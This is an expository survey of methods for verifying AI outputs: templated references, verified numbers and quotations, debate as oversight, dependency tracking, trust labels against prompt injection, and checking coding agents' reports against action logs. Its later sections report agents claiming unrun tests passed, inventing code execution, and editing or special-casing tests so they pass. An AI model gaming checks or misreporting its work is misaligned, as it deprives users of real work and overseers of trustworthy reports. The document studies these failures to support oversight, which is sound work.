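| Report defects within `{{ entry_1.value }}` | Report defects within 30 days | the limit for defects is 60 days |
| Return it within `{{ entry_2.value }}` of delivery | Return it within 14 days of delivery | entry 2 covers only later parcels |

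Software can prevent the last error by using the delivery date in the order system to choose the entry. For the other two, the retailer could store whole approved sentences for the software to insert. The replies would be stiffer, and the model could still pick the wrong sentence, but the customer would see that the sentence was about returns and not defects. Any wording the model writes itself still needs a checker that can judge meaning.

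### References to fields in a table

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) developed this method for language models under the name SymGen. Older programs filled fixed templates with data, so their text was formulaic. With SymGen, the language model writes a new template each time. Given the statistics of a basketball game, for example, it writes a report with references such as `{{ visitor.city }}`, and a program replaces each reference with the value from the table. References can include simple calculations, such as the sum of two fields. If the program can't resolve a reference, it can print "undefined". Readers can point at a number in the finished report to see which field it came from.

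A reference to the wrong field is hard to notice when both fields contain the same number, so three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 games. They judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. A simple program that added references by searching the finished text for values from the table got only 35% and 46% right, presumably because many fields in a basketball table share the same small numbers. Recording a value's source during writing is much easier than working it out later.

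In tests on three kinds of text, at most 4% of outputs contained a reference that the program couldn't resolve. The quality of the writing didn't drop in most tests on short biographies, but it was usually a little lower for basketball reports. In a study with human readers, the references cut the average time needed to verify a text by 20%.

References did not make the texts more complete. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of 167 famous scientists from data. They altered the facts in some versions to test whether the text would match the data or what the model had learned in training. The model then answered questions using only the obituaries. With references, 71.8% of the answers matched the data, compared with 69.1% without. When the prompt included two examples, 78.6% matched with references and 79.3% without. This score also counts omitted facts as errors,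 and the researchers suspect that the versions with references contained slightly less information.

### Numbers marked as verified

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a protocol that lets the model type a number but requires it to attach the identifier of an entry. A program compares the number with the entry before displaying it. In a demonstration with World Bank data, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412% with the identifier 0328, and the model tags its answer like this:

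```
<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>
```

The demonstration requires exact equality, so the program displays the number with a warning. If the rules allowed rounding to two decimal places, the number would get a "verified" mark. A number without a tag appears with no mark. The display program adds the marks, so a tick that the model types in its reply doesn't count as a mark.

The operator chooses how closely the numbers must match. The main options are:

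```
exact:      shown = stored
rounded:    round(shown) = round(stored)
tolerance:  |shown - stored| <= max(a, b × |stored|),
            and the text includes a word such as "about"
```

Here *a* is a fixed margin and *b* a proportional one. The rounding rule is too loose because it rounds both numbers. If it allows rounding to whole percentages and the stored value is 5.7%, a reply of 6.4% passes because both round to 6%. Comparing the number in the reply with the rounded stored value would fix this.

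Solatorio proves that a number can get the mark only if it matches an entry under the chosen rule. The proof doesn't establish that the model picked the right entry. A growth rate for Vietnam in a sentence about the Philippines would pass if the model attached the identifier for Vietnam's entry. The protocol also doesn't yet cover numbers the model calculates, such as the difference between two years. Solatorio gives no measured error rates and mentions only early experiments in which models tagged their numbers with "reasonable recall".

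In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the data it had received described the figure as a projection. With rounding allowed, the number would have carried a verified mark. Solatorio warns that users may take such a mark as a guarantee of the whole statement.

### Exact quotations

Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the same sequence of characters. Readers also find quotations easier to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions mostly by joining quotations together, then rewrite those answers more freely. Paid annotators timed themselves checking each sentence against the sources, and paraphrasing alone raised that time by more than 40%. A reader who knows that a quotation is exact only has to check that it fits its original context,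 whereas a paraphrase may also have changed the meaning.

But the annotators found the quoted answers less useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer joined four passages about the films and their directors, and the reader had to work out that one director was Argentine and the other British. A freer version began with "No", but exact matching can't check that conclusion because it appears in none of the quotations. Quotations therefore work best when the source already contains the answer, as with a contract term.

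*INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a free research tool at Stanford University that quotes documents exactly and labels everything else. The tool covers formerly secret records of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies. A researcher selects a set of documents, and Anthropic's Claude answers questions about them. Every factual claim needs either a document identifier linked to the original or the label [DK], for "domain knowledge" from the model's training. The label [INT] marks interpretations that go beyond the literal text.

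INDRA holds back each answer until a script has compared its quotations with the documents and removed any it can't find. The script doesn't use a language model. Many of the documents are old scans in which text-recognition software has misread some characters, so the script also accepts near matches. This keeps the script from removing genuine quotations, but it could also let through a misquotation with a small error, such as a wrong digit.

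Akselrad and Proctor compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5 on the same documents. None of INDRA's 3,643 quotations were fabricated, largely because its script deletes quotations it can't match. Sonnet 5 on its own fabricated only a handful. It more often attributed a genuine quotation to the wrong document, in 5.1% of cases with a small set of documents and 9.2% with a large one. INDRA's rates were 0.5% and 0.6%. To catch this error, a script has to search the cited document, because a search of the whole collection would find the quotation and pass it.

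The [DK] labels are probably less reliable than the quotation check. According to Akselrad and Proctor, a script adds the label to claims it can't find in the selected documents, so the system doesn't depend on the model to identify which claims come from its training. A script can search for names, numbers and phrases, but without a language model it can't easily check whether a paraphrase follows from a document.

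Quoting a source exactly also doesn't protect against dishonesty in the source. Some of the companies chose their words knowing that a court might read them. In one session, INDRA concluded from Exxon's employee magazines that the company had treated climate as a debated subject but took it seriously. Akselrad and Proctor consider this conclusion naive, because Exxon was campaigning to undermine climate science by the 1980s.

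### Verified quotations in debates

Exact quotations matter even more to a judge who can't read the source. Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied this situation in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) as a model for overseeing AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the debate. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified otherwise, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

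Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. The accuracy of language model judges rose from 48% to 76%. Accuracy rose less, to 78% for people and 54% for models, when a single model advised the judges and argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

The marks made it hard for a debater to pass off an invented passage as part of the story. Without quotations, model judges did worse because debaters could lie more easily. The judges did best when debaters could only quote, so the debaters' arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions. Removing a quotation that fails verification, as INDRA does, is therefore safer than labelling it.

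The marks could not stop a model from quoting selectively. Single advisers with the wrong answer often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that disproved it. In 74% of the human judges' mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the same problem from an earlier experiment with human judges. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but only if the opponent finds it. In 67% of the mistakes after debates, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

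Much of the benefit seems to have come from showing the judge parts of a text it couldn't otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a similar quotation tool on three sets of questions about articles. Model judges that saw a debate did better than judges with neither a debate nor the article, but not better than judges that could read the article themselves. On tasks such as maths and logic, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over answering directly.

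Later studies have found some benefits without hidden texts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

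People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that fall.

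Debate can also help in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Training it to act as a critic as well kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The critiques had to be limited in length, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

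An operator whose checker can read the whole record could use a single critic instead of a debate, since no passages are hidden from the checker. The critic could search the record for entries that count against a reply, while software checks that the reply's quotations match the record exactly. If a reply about a parcel delivered on 2 July quoted the 30-day clause, the critic could cite the amendment that replaced it.

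## Recording what each conclusion rests on

Marking a contract term as superseded changes only that entry, but the system may already have stored conclusions drawn from the old value. Suppose the record says that a customer can return a parcel until 28 July, a deadline calculated from the delivery date. If someone then corrects the delivery date, the old deadline stays in the record and a checker will accept replies that repeat it. To find such conclusions, the system has to store what each one rests on.

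Truth-maintenance systems record what each conclusion rests on. In the version that computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, the program stores each belief with its justifications, which list the beliefs that led to it. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows these lists to find the conclusions that used it. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name, and it fits better because the program tracks reasons but cannot determine whether a premise is true.

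### A worked example

Suppose the retailer's record contains four claims about one parcel:

```
A  The parcel arrived on 28 June.                 premise, courier's file
B  Parcels delivered by 30 June have 30 days.     premise, contract
C  The last day for a return is 28 July.          from A and B
D  A return on 20 July would be in time.          from C
```

The courier then corrects the delivery date to 2 July, so the retailer withdraws A. C loses its only justification, and so does D, which rested on C. B still stands. Under the 14-day limit, the last day is now 16 July, so D is false.

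If the corrected date had been 27 June, D would have lost its justification in the same way but would still have been true, because the deadline would have moved by only a day. A conclusion that loses its support should be worked out again, but it may still be correct. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) makes the same point about claims stored by AI agents and recommends testing each claim directly rather than only checking whether something related to it has changed.

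A conclusion can also have more than one justification. Suppose a manager had separately extended this customer's deadline to 31 July, and the record contains the extension as claim E. D then has two justifications, C and E, and withdrawing A removes only the first. The general rule is:

```
a conclusion stands if it has at least one justification
in which every claim stands
```

Two claims that justify only each other must not count, since neither would have any outside support.

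Language models often make mistakes when they have to work out for themselves whether a conclusion still holds after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested ten models on small puzzles. In one, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the highest score, so B is still the right answer after the user withdraws B's priority. Models often dropped answers that still had this kind of support. Letting them reason briefly first improved their accuracy but didn't solve the problem.

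### Translating a conversation into a map

Doyle's system received its justifications from the program that did the reasoning, but people in conversation rarely say which earlier statement a conclusion depends on. *Grounded Continuation*, first published in May 2026 and later revised, uses a language model called the Interpreter to find these links. The Interpreter translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program, the symbolic engine, then applies these operations to a dependency map of the claims, their status and the links between them.

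One of the paper's examples is an invented conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of failing logins and payments. The table paraphrases some of their remarks.

| Operation | Remark | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Login traffic is three times its normal level. | adds an active claim with no supports |
| Hypothesise | The overloaded data store may be causing the login failures. | adds an active claim and links it to its supports |
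| Support | That much traffic could exhaust the data store. | links new evidence to a claim |
| Undermine | The error code doesn't fit that explanation. | marks the claim as weakened |
| Revise | The login failures are a separate problem. | marks the claim as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | The "database" alert is really about the data store. | adds an idea nobody had considered |
| Resolve | The whole chain of failures starts with the login bug. | marks the claim as resolved, meaning accepted |
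| Question | Why is login traffic so high? | adds an open question |

The engineers first blame the data store for the login failures, then discover that a login bug is overloading the data store. The map keeps the abandoned explanation along with the evidence against it. If a model's later reply relies on that explanation, the check should flag the reply even though the explanation still appears in the conversation.

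### The grounded check and the affected set

Let Dep(a) be the claims on which claim a directly rests. Dep\*(a) contains a itself, its direct supports, their supports and so on. An output that asserts claim a is grounded under this condition:

```
every claim in Dep*(a) is active or resolved
```

An output that matches no claim in the map counts as ungrounded. *Grounded Continuation* suggests that ungrounded outputs should lead to a retry, a retraction or human review.

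To find what a withdrawn claim b affects, the engine follows the links in the other direction:

```
Affected(b)  = every claim that has b among its direct supports
Affected*(b) = those claims, the claims that rest on them, and so on
```

In the parcel example, Dep\*(D) is {D, C, A, B}. Once A is withdrawn, a reply that promises a return on 20 July fails the check. Affected(A) contains only C, while Affected\*(A) contains both C and D.

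Neither calculation needs a language model. Each visits a claim or link at most once, so its running time grows at most linearly with the number of claims and links. In artificial maps of up to 2,000 turns, finding the affected claims took less than half a microsecond, although on average fewer than one claim depended on the withdrawn one.

The paper proves that the check accepts an output exactly when all its recorded supports stand, and that Affected\*(b) contains exactly the recorded dependents of b. The guarantees therefore hold for the actual conversation only if the map is faithful to it. If the Interpreter misses the link from A to C, the promise about 20 July still passes the check after the retailer withdraws A. The proof also assumes that the system has matched the output to the right claim.

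The map is also weaker than Doyle's approach because it puts all the supports of a claim into one set, and the check requires every one of them to stand. Adding evidence for a claim can therefore make the claim more likely to become ungrounded. If D rested on both C and the manager's extension, withdrawing A would make D ungrounded even though the extension is enough by itself.

### Results with structured updates

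*Grounded Continuation* tested five older models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, on questions about changing facts. In the first group of runs, the engine received each change in a structured form based on the test data, so no language model had to interpret it.

One test in MemoryAgentBench presents up to 18,332 numbered facts and asks for current values. Later facts replace 35–40% of the earlier ones. Each question needs either a single fact or a chain of several. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five models. In the middle row, the system used the same keyword search as in the top row, but only on facts that were still current.

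| Evidence given to the model | Single-fact questions | Multi-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all facts | 0.46–0.95 | 0.04–0.13 |
| Search over current facts | 0.93–0.98 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Current facts selected by following links | 0.94–0.98 | 0.64–0.74 |

Removing outdated facts explains nearly all of the improvement on single-fact questions. On multi-fact questions, most of the improvement came from following links between facts that mention the same thing, for instance from a sport to the country where it began and then to that country's capital. The grounded check uses links between premises and conclusions instead, so the large gain on multi-fact questions is little evidence that dependency tracking helps.

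The test's answer key also lowered the scores. For 61 of the 400 multi-fact questions, the search could reach the expected answer only by using a fact that a later fact had replaced.

ReviseQA is a closer test of dependency tracking. In each of its 930 scenarios, the premises change seven times, and after each change the model must say whether a conclusion still holds. The models answered correctly after both of the first two changes in 36–51% of scenarios with ordinary retrieval, and in 51–63% when the map supplied the premises the conclusion rested on. For all seven changes, the share rose only from 12–28% to 16–35%, so even with the right premises, the models made at least one mistake in most scenarios.

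A separate test used investigation files that came with correct dependency links. A program that followed all the links found exactly the right set of affected steps in all 64 scenarios, compared with 13 when it followed only direct links. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the links for the whole case. When the links are correct, the program's main advantages over a model are predictability and lower cost.

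### Results from raw text

In the second group of runs, GPT-4o acted as the Interpreter and produced every update from ordinary text. Accuracy on the first two tests barely changed. On numbered facts, it stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the structured runs for the three models tested, although only on the two shorter sets of facts. On ReviseQA, it stayed within 2.3 points after two changes and within 2 points after seven.

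The numbered facts are easy to interpret because they are short, uniform sentences. The engineers' conversation was harder to interpret. Even with the current state of the map in its prompt, GPT-4o identified exactly the right operations for only 52% of the utterances. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 63% overall, but for only 30% at the four turning points, such as when the engineers abandoned an explanation. These figures are rough because they come from repeated runs on a single 13-turn conversation.

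The most realistic test used 20 long conversations from BEAM. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On questions where some of the evidence had been revised later in the conversation, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the five models. On questions where none of the evidence had been revised, the average was 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with retrieval, a difference that chance could explain. The map therefore seems to help with revised facts but not with long conversations in general.

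The Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to build the map from a set of facts only about 6,000 tokens long. The map saved enough tokens to make up for this after about 16 questions, compared with putting all the facts into the context each time. Ordinary retrieval already uses short prompts, so the same token counts imply that the map would need more than 130 questions to make up for it compared with retrieval.

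All these scores measure how well models answer when the map supplies their evidence. None of the experiments tested the check as a filter by running it on a mix of grounded and ungrounded outputs and counting how many ungrounded ones it stopped or how many grounded ones it rejected.

### What missing links cost

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested maps built by newer models. An agent made a plan for purchasing, scheduling or allocating resources, and then the facts changed four times. After each change, the model redid either every decision or only those the map marked as affected. The table gives the share of plans that were entirely correct after a change, across 120 workflows.

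| Method | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Redo every decision | 99.4% | 100% |
| Use a map built by the model | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Use a correct map | 98.0% | 100% |

The third row suggests that the method works and that most of the errors came from the maps. Sol's maps contained no false links but lacked about 18% of the true ones. In a smaller test, deleting about 30% of the links from the models' maps left neither model with a correct plan. A plan counted as wrong if any of its roughly 15 decisions was wrong, so a few missing links could make many plans wrong.

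Links can be missing even when the original decision was sound. An agent that finds supplier A eligible may never read about suppliers B and C. If A later becomes ineligible, the map has no link to B or C. Retinraj therefore gave the model that built the map a list of all records and their field names, without the values it hadn't read. On 60 new workflows, Sol then got every plan right, but Luna got 84.8% right, compared with 99.6% when it redid every decision. With Sol, the corrected method saved only 4% of the cost. For tasks this small, redoing every decision is the safer choice.

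Finding links in conversation is harder still. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon, which makes a review at 3 pm possible. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon but says nothing about the review. The paper's system, StateGraph, has to recognise that the review depended on the free afternoon.

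For each possible link between two claims, StateGraph asks a language model whether the second claim would still hold if the first failed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first claim supports the second but the second could hold without it, the link is weak. When a premise fails, the system withdraws a strictly dependent claim unless it finds other support. It marks a weakly dependent claim as uncertain if no other support remains.

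The researchers wrote 50 test cases and scored how accurately each system found the conclusions that a change had undermined. StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100, and a model with the full history in its context scored 59.5. StateGraph's rate of wrong withdrawals was 5.2%, which rose to 21.0% when the researchers turned off the search for other support. A system that requires every support to stand, like the one in *Grounded Continuation*, could make many such errors.

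StateGraph's links were much less accurate than its final decisions. It correctly identified at most 47% of the true links but missed only 10.8% of the conclusions it should have withdrawn. Wang and colleagues point out that some links don't affect the result, because the dependent claim stands either way, but that may not explain the whole gap. The researchers no longer have a record of how many runs they did, so the results need repeating. The same model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, proposed the links, tested them and looked for other support, so one misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

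Software can avoid some of these errors by recording which facts it uses for each result. If a program calculates the retailer's deadlines, it can store the delivery date and contract entry it used. When the date changes, rerunning the program can also lead to a different contract entry. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that a system should record which checks failed in earlier revisions and include them in the next one. Otherwise an unfinished repair could go unnoticed once the change that prompted it is no longer new.

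### Labels for untrusted content

A system can also track whether untrusted content could have influenced a claim. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual rule for two labels:

```
trusted + trusted    = trusted
trusted + untrusted  = untrusted
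```

For AI agents, the main purpose of these labels is to stop prompt injection, in which text in an email or on a web page acts as an instruction to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message, a program checks the labels and blocks the action if it would violate the policy. The policy can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message.

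A language model combines everything in its context, so a single untrusted email could cause all its later outputs to be labeled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses this "label explosion", which makes the labels too broad to be useful. FIDES limits the problem by storing untrusted text in variables. The model that plans the work can pass a variable to a tool without reading the text, and a second model with no access to tools can read the text and extract what the task needs. The system can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. CaMeL, another design from 2025, also keeps outside data away from the planning. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as separating control flow (which steps the agent takes) from the data those steps handle.

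Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks, and none against FIDES with them. But they had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. In a real system, someone has to work out in advance which fields an attacker could control.

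The protection also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Without attacks or label checks, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four areas. With the checks, it completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using the variables.

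Some tasks require an exception for a particular use of untrusted data. In *Trident* (2026), an agent reads the amount to pay from an untrusted invoice, and the payment rule accepts that amount up to a cap. After the payment, the account balance is untrusted too, because the invoice influenced it.

A trust label describes who could have influenced a value, not whether the value is true. If the retailer's contracts desk enters 60 days by mistake, the false entry is still labelled trusted. The date a customer gives for a parcel's arrival is labelled untrusted even when it is correct. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's email could make the second model produce an empty summary, which the agent might then send without breaking the policy. A trusted entry can also go out of date, as in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), where an agent's memory still points to the correct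 source after a newer document has replaced it.

A record therefore needs one field for the trust label and another for whether the claim still stands. If the date in claim A came from the customer instead of the courier, C and D would inherit the untrusted label even though both still stood.

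## Comparing an agent's report with the log of its actions

Software can record an agent's work as it happens, so checking the agent's statements about that work requires no extraction. An agent reads files, edits them and runs commands through a surrounding program called the harness, which carries out each request and returns the result. The harness can log every action, and a checker can compare the agent's final report with the log.

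Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to update its deadline program for the new 14-day limit. The harness gives each event an identifier and notes which version of the files it applied to:

```
e41  edit returns.py   saved as version 8
e42  run all tests     version 8: 46 passed, 0 failed, 2 skipped; exit code 0
e43  final report      "I changed returns.py and all tests passed.
                        The program now applies the 14-day limit."
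```

A skipped test is one that the test program did not run, for instance because a needed file was missing. One of the two skipped tests here checked the 14-day limit.

| Statement in the report | Logged event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed `returns.py` | e41 | supported |
| All tests passed | e42: 46 of 48 passed | not supported |
| The program applies the 14-day limit | no test of the limit ran | not addressed |

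The exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, and 0 normally means success. Common test programs return 0 even if they skipped some tests, so a checker that read only the exit code would accept the second statement. The harness could also insert the counts from e42 into the report, as with the contract terms.

The version numbers matter because an agent may keep editing after its last test. *AgentSWE (2026)* describes tests in which coding agents built other agents. Six of their final reports contained unsupported claims, and in four of those six, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the file differed from every version it had run.

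Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. A logged edit is enough to support "I edited the file", but "the bug is fixed" needs an event that verified the fix. In one session they examined, the agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

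### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

As with extracted facts, the agent should have no permission to change the log entries. Anthropic first ran each hosted agent in a single container (an isolated environment) that also held the session log, so if the container failed, the log was lost. The log is now separate from the container, the harness and the model's context. The harness adds events with `emitEvent` and uses `getEvents` to read back any range of them, such as those just before a particular moment. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event.

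Someone with access to the stored log could still alter it, but tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable. In one common design, each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so if an entry is changed or deleted, the code in the next one no longer matches. The logger also signs the entries with a secret key, since otherwise an intruder could recalculate the codes.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran coding agents in a closed environment while a program outside it signed every tool call. When Ghosh deleted four entries from one log and adjusted the file's table of contents to match, verification failed. A valid signature doesn't prove that the log was complete when the program wrote it, and whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry.

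The log also recorded actions that a comparison of the files before and after each run would have missed. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed a test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original.

In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) considers a log of actions unnecessary for an agent that books meetings but essential for one that spends money or advises customers.

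### How often agents misreport their work

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number that was not prime and described tests it claimed to have run on it. Checking such claims against a log of the model's actions would have shown that they were false, because the log would have contained no code executions.

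Agents now usually have the tools and use them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall (2026)* compared four coding agents. Tool calls could be matched to final messages for two of them, and those two had run the tests before writing the message in all 288 steps. The comparison still found 13 confirmed cases of agents claiming more than they had achieved, so checking only whether the tests ran is not enough.

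*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how often agents' reports on everyday coding contain false or unsupported claims. The researchers compared 435 reports from real sessions with the preceding logs and found at least one such claim in 162 (37%). They did not count claims they could not settle from the logs, so the true share may be higher. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and the share may differ for company projects.

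Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13% misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Users had to send an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged claim.

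Other studies compare agents' claims of success with the actual outcome. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write programs to control robots. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed simulated customer-service conversations with eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSWE* | delivered runs of modified agents that made a claim the logs contradict | 13 of 33 |
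| *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra | failed robot tasks reported as successes | 3 of 20 |
| *CodeActionBench*, Claude Opus in two harnesses | failed robot tasks reported as successes | 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 |
| Advani, airline and retail | failed service tasks reported as completed | 45% and 47% |
| Advani, telecoms | failed service tasks reported as completed | 3% |

The service agents failed about 22% of the airline and retail tasks, so roughly one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success. The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer could check whether a repair had worked, though Advani cautions that a single domain can't establish the cause.

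System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, show large improvements in honesty. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against deception, so these results don't show how often the models mislead users in ordinary use.

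Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log (2026)* adds that the card describes failures in 886 sessions of internal use, in which the model sometimes skipped easy checks or presented guesses as facts.

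*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions and reports that the number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those problems, but they did not necessarily become more common, because the total was shrinking.

### What reports leave out

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. Ghosh gave Claude models programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed in 39 of 180 runs, each time by adding code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, while Opus 5.5 passed in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120. Across a larger set of runs, Sonnet and Opus used this shortcut 52 times and never mentioned it while working. But when Ghosh asked for a final report, including anything the user should know, the models disclosed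 the shortcut every time.

Asking for a report is therefore an easy safeguard, although a less open-ended question might bring fewer admissions. Simply adding "This session is recorded" to the instructions also cut Sonnet's shortcuts from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks. An instruction not to write special code for tests cut them to 1, so a reminder of what is acceptable may matter more than the prospect of being caught.

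Most omissions are harmless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions from the same collection that Yang and colleagues used, and found that the average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a complete account would be unreadable. Instead of flagging every omission, a checker could search the log for a few kinds of event that a report should always mention, such as skipped tests, edits to tests and failed commands.

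### Task lists with one editable field

A log of past actions doesn't show how much work remains. This is a problem for tasks that last many sessions, because an agent that starts with an empty context may see a half-finished program and declare it complete. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a method for keeping such work on track. As *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the method, explains, the first agent turns the user's request into a list of requirements, often more than 200, and marks each one as not yet passing. For the retailer, one item might be:

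```
description:  a parcel delivered on 2 July can go back until 16 July
steps:        enter the delivery date; read the deadline shown
passes:       false
```

Later agents implement the requirements one at a time and may change only the `passes` field. JR Academy's guide to the method adds that they may not edit or remove test items. This prevents an agent from finishing early by deleting a difficult requirement. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than formatted text. This suggests the restriction depended at least partly on the model following instructions. Software could enforce it by rejecting any change to the other fields.

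The agent can still set `passes` to true too early. Anthropic's agents often did so after testing parts of a program separately, even when the finished feature didn't work for a user. A stricter harness could prevent the agent from editing the field, and set it to true only after logging a successful run of the listed steps on the current version. In a later design, Anthropic divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, so a separate agent also checks the program that the generator writes.

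### Working out what a logged event means

A passing test may not have tested the change. In a case from *DecepEval (2026)*, a benchmark for deception by agents, an agent reported that all tests were passing and the task was complete. The visible tests had passed, but the agent had never modified the program it was supposed to repair. The two tests meant to detect the fault used empty input, so the faulty part never ran. A log would support the claim that the tests passed, but the checker would have to notice the missing edit to reject the claim that the task was complete.

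An agent can also take a real action that doesn't do what the user asked. In one case from Yang and colleagues' collection, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in a program. The agent instead edited a list on the settings page and reported that the message would appear on the card. The log contains the edit, but finding the mistake requires comparing the edit with the user's request and the program's structure.

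The harness's log may also be incomplete, because it records the command an agent runs but not necessarily the processes that command starts or the outside servers it contacts. Ghosh's system detected one attempted network connection only because the operating system counted network traffic separately. The connection probably came from an automatic update check, which the agent had not explicitly requested. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 admitted errors unclassified because they couldn't determine the state of the work from the logs.

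A program can misread even simple results. Ghosh's checker treated the exit code of a combined command as the test result, so it recorded a pass if a test failed but the next part of the command succeeded. Agents make similar mistakes. One filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

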